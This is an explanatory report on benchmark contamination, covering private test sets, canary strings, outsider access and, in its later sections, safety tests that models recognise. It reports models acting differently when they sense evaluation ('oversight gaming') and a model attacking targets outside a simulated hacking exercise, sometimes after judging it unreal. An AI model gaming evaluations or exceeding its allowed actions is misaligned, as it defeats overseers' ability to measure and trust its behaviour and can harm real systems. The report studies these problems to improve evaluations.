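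| Held-out part of the Legal Agent Benchmark | The legal software company Harvey has not published it | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
| ArXivMath | Its authors take new problems from research papers every month | Each month's problems soon become old |
| DeepSWE | Its authors wrote 113 programming tasks from scratch | Hidden tests reject some valid solutions |
| Recent version of ExploitBench | It uses flaws from June to August 2026 | It has only 20 flaws, and some may be impossible to exploit |

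A private test set is most useful alongside a public one of the same kind. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public part of the Legal Agent Benchmark and 10.4% on Harvey's held-out part. If the two parts are equally difficult, there is no sign here that memorisation inflated the public score.

A new question can be used safely only until a model's training data includes it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 71 ArXivMath problems from March and April 2026 to avoid overlap with its training data. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so the same problems would not be a safe test for it. Test authors therefore have to keep writing new questions, and each set may differ in difficulty, which makes progress hard to track. Giving old and new models the same fresh set solves this, but the evaluator has to run the old models again.

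Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and 731 of its tasks are public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these tasks and estimates that about 30% were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. Outsiders could not have done this for a private test, so the owner of such a test should let independent reviewers see the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish them when it retires the test.

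Running a private test on a commercial model also means sending the questions to the developer's computers. The test's owner needs the developer to promise not to store the questions or train on them, and usually cannot check whether the developer kept that promise.

### Canary strings in test files

A benchmark's author can put the same canary string in every file of the test so that developers can delete any training document that contains it. The author can also check whether a model completes the string from its first half. If the missing half has 16 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 quintillion, so a model that succeeds almost certainly trained on text containing the string.

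Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, but it protects only copies that keep the string. People who paste a question into a forum rarely copy the canary with it, and translations and screenshots lose it too. SWE-bench's bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so the originals contain no canary. Checking whether a model can complete the string is also inconclusive, because the model may have learned the string from a web page about canaries instead of from the questions, or may have trained on the test without memorising the string.

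OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly by canary strings and that authors protect published test files with passwords. A password stops crawlers that don't try to bypass it, and Anthropic states that its crawler does not access password-protected pages. Neither measure works once someone posts the questions elsewhere without the canary string or password.

### Access for outsiders

A developer benefits from finding little memorisation, so someone else should be able to repeat its checks. Outsiders can question a model through its public interface, as Endor Labs could test Fable 5's code. Deeper checks require access that only the developer can give. For searches of the training data, however, the developer could return only the scores, as Zhang and colleagues proposed.

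Such access takes staff time, carries a risk of leaks and has to last long enough for proper testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. Apollo could not read the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5. An outside check of memorisation would have similar limits unless the agreement also covered earlier models and the training data.

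### Safety tests that a model recognises

In a capability test, memorisation usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a safety test, the model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. It might remember the scenario from a published paper or notice that a new scenario looks artificial. A detector of memorised content could help only with the remembered scenario.

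OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored can be treated much like contaminated tests. It calls such written reasoning "verbalized metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test's meaning. A model can recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, much as it can memorise a question without using the memory.

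Evaluators can report safety results with and without the recognised cases. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but it also showed awareness of a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model did so, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so recognition that appeared in the written reasoning does not explain the improvement.

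Leaving out these cases does not remove the runs in which a model recognises the test without saying so. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all runs, but never when it recognises the test. If it recognises the test in half of the runs, it misbehaves in 2% of the others. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, mostly without saying so, it misbehaves in 10% of the others. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so such reasoning may be an increasingly poor guide.

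Recognition was more common in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Apollo Research found signs of it in the reasoning of 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's safety.

Activations can reveal recognition that the model does not express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a check on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examined transcripts of safety tests, and a judge rated each from 1 to 10. The judge rated 43% of them 6 or higher, meaning that awareness of the test seemed connected to a specific choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's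 behaviour, or in which direction.

The direction of the effect matters because a model that recognises a test may act more carefully, expecting a grade, or more recklessly, believing that nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI's system card includes the results. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly prohibited it. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes identified real flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it is right that the environment is simulated, the results are weaker evidence of danger in the real world. But other models have attacked real systems after calling them simulated.

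New scenarios are necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI built some of Astra's safety tests after training had ended, so the model could not have memorised them, but it could still recognise them as tests. Replaying real tasks makes recognition less likely. To measure how realistic its replays were, OpenAI had a judge model pick the real record from a pair containing one real record and one replay. The judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation. But replays require records of private work and contain few of the rare situations that safety tests need to cover.

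To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, evaluators have to vary recognition while keeping the task the same. They could run more and less artificial versions of each scenario, or suppress the activations associated with being tested. Anthropic included suppression experiments in its assessment of Mythos 5. Suppressing activations can also disturb other abilities, so a change in behaviour might have another cause. Evaluators would need to check that suppressing unrelated activations by the same amount does not produce a similar change.
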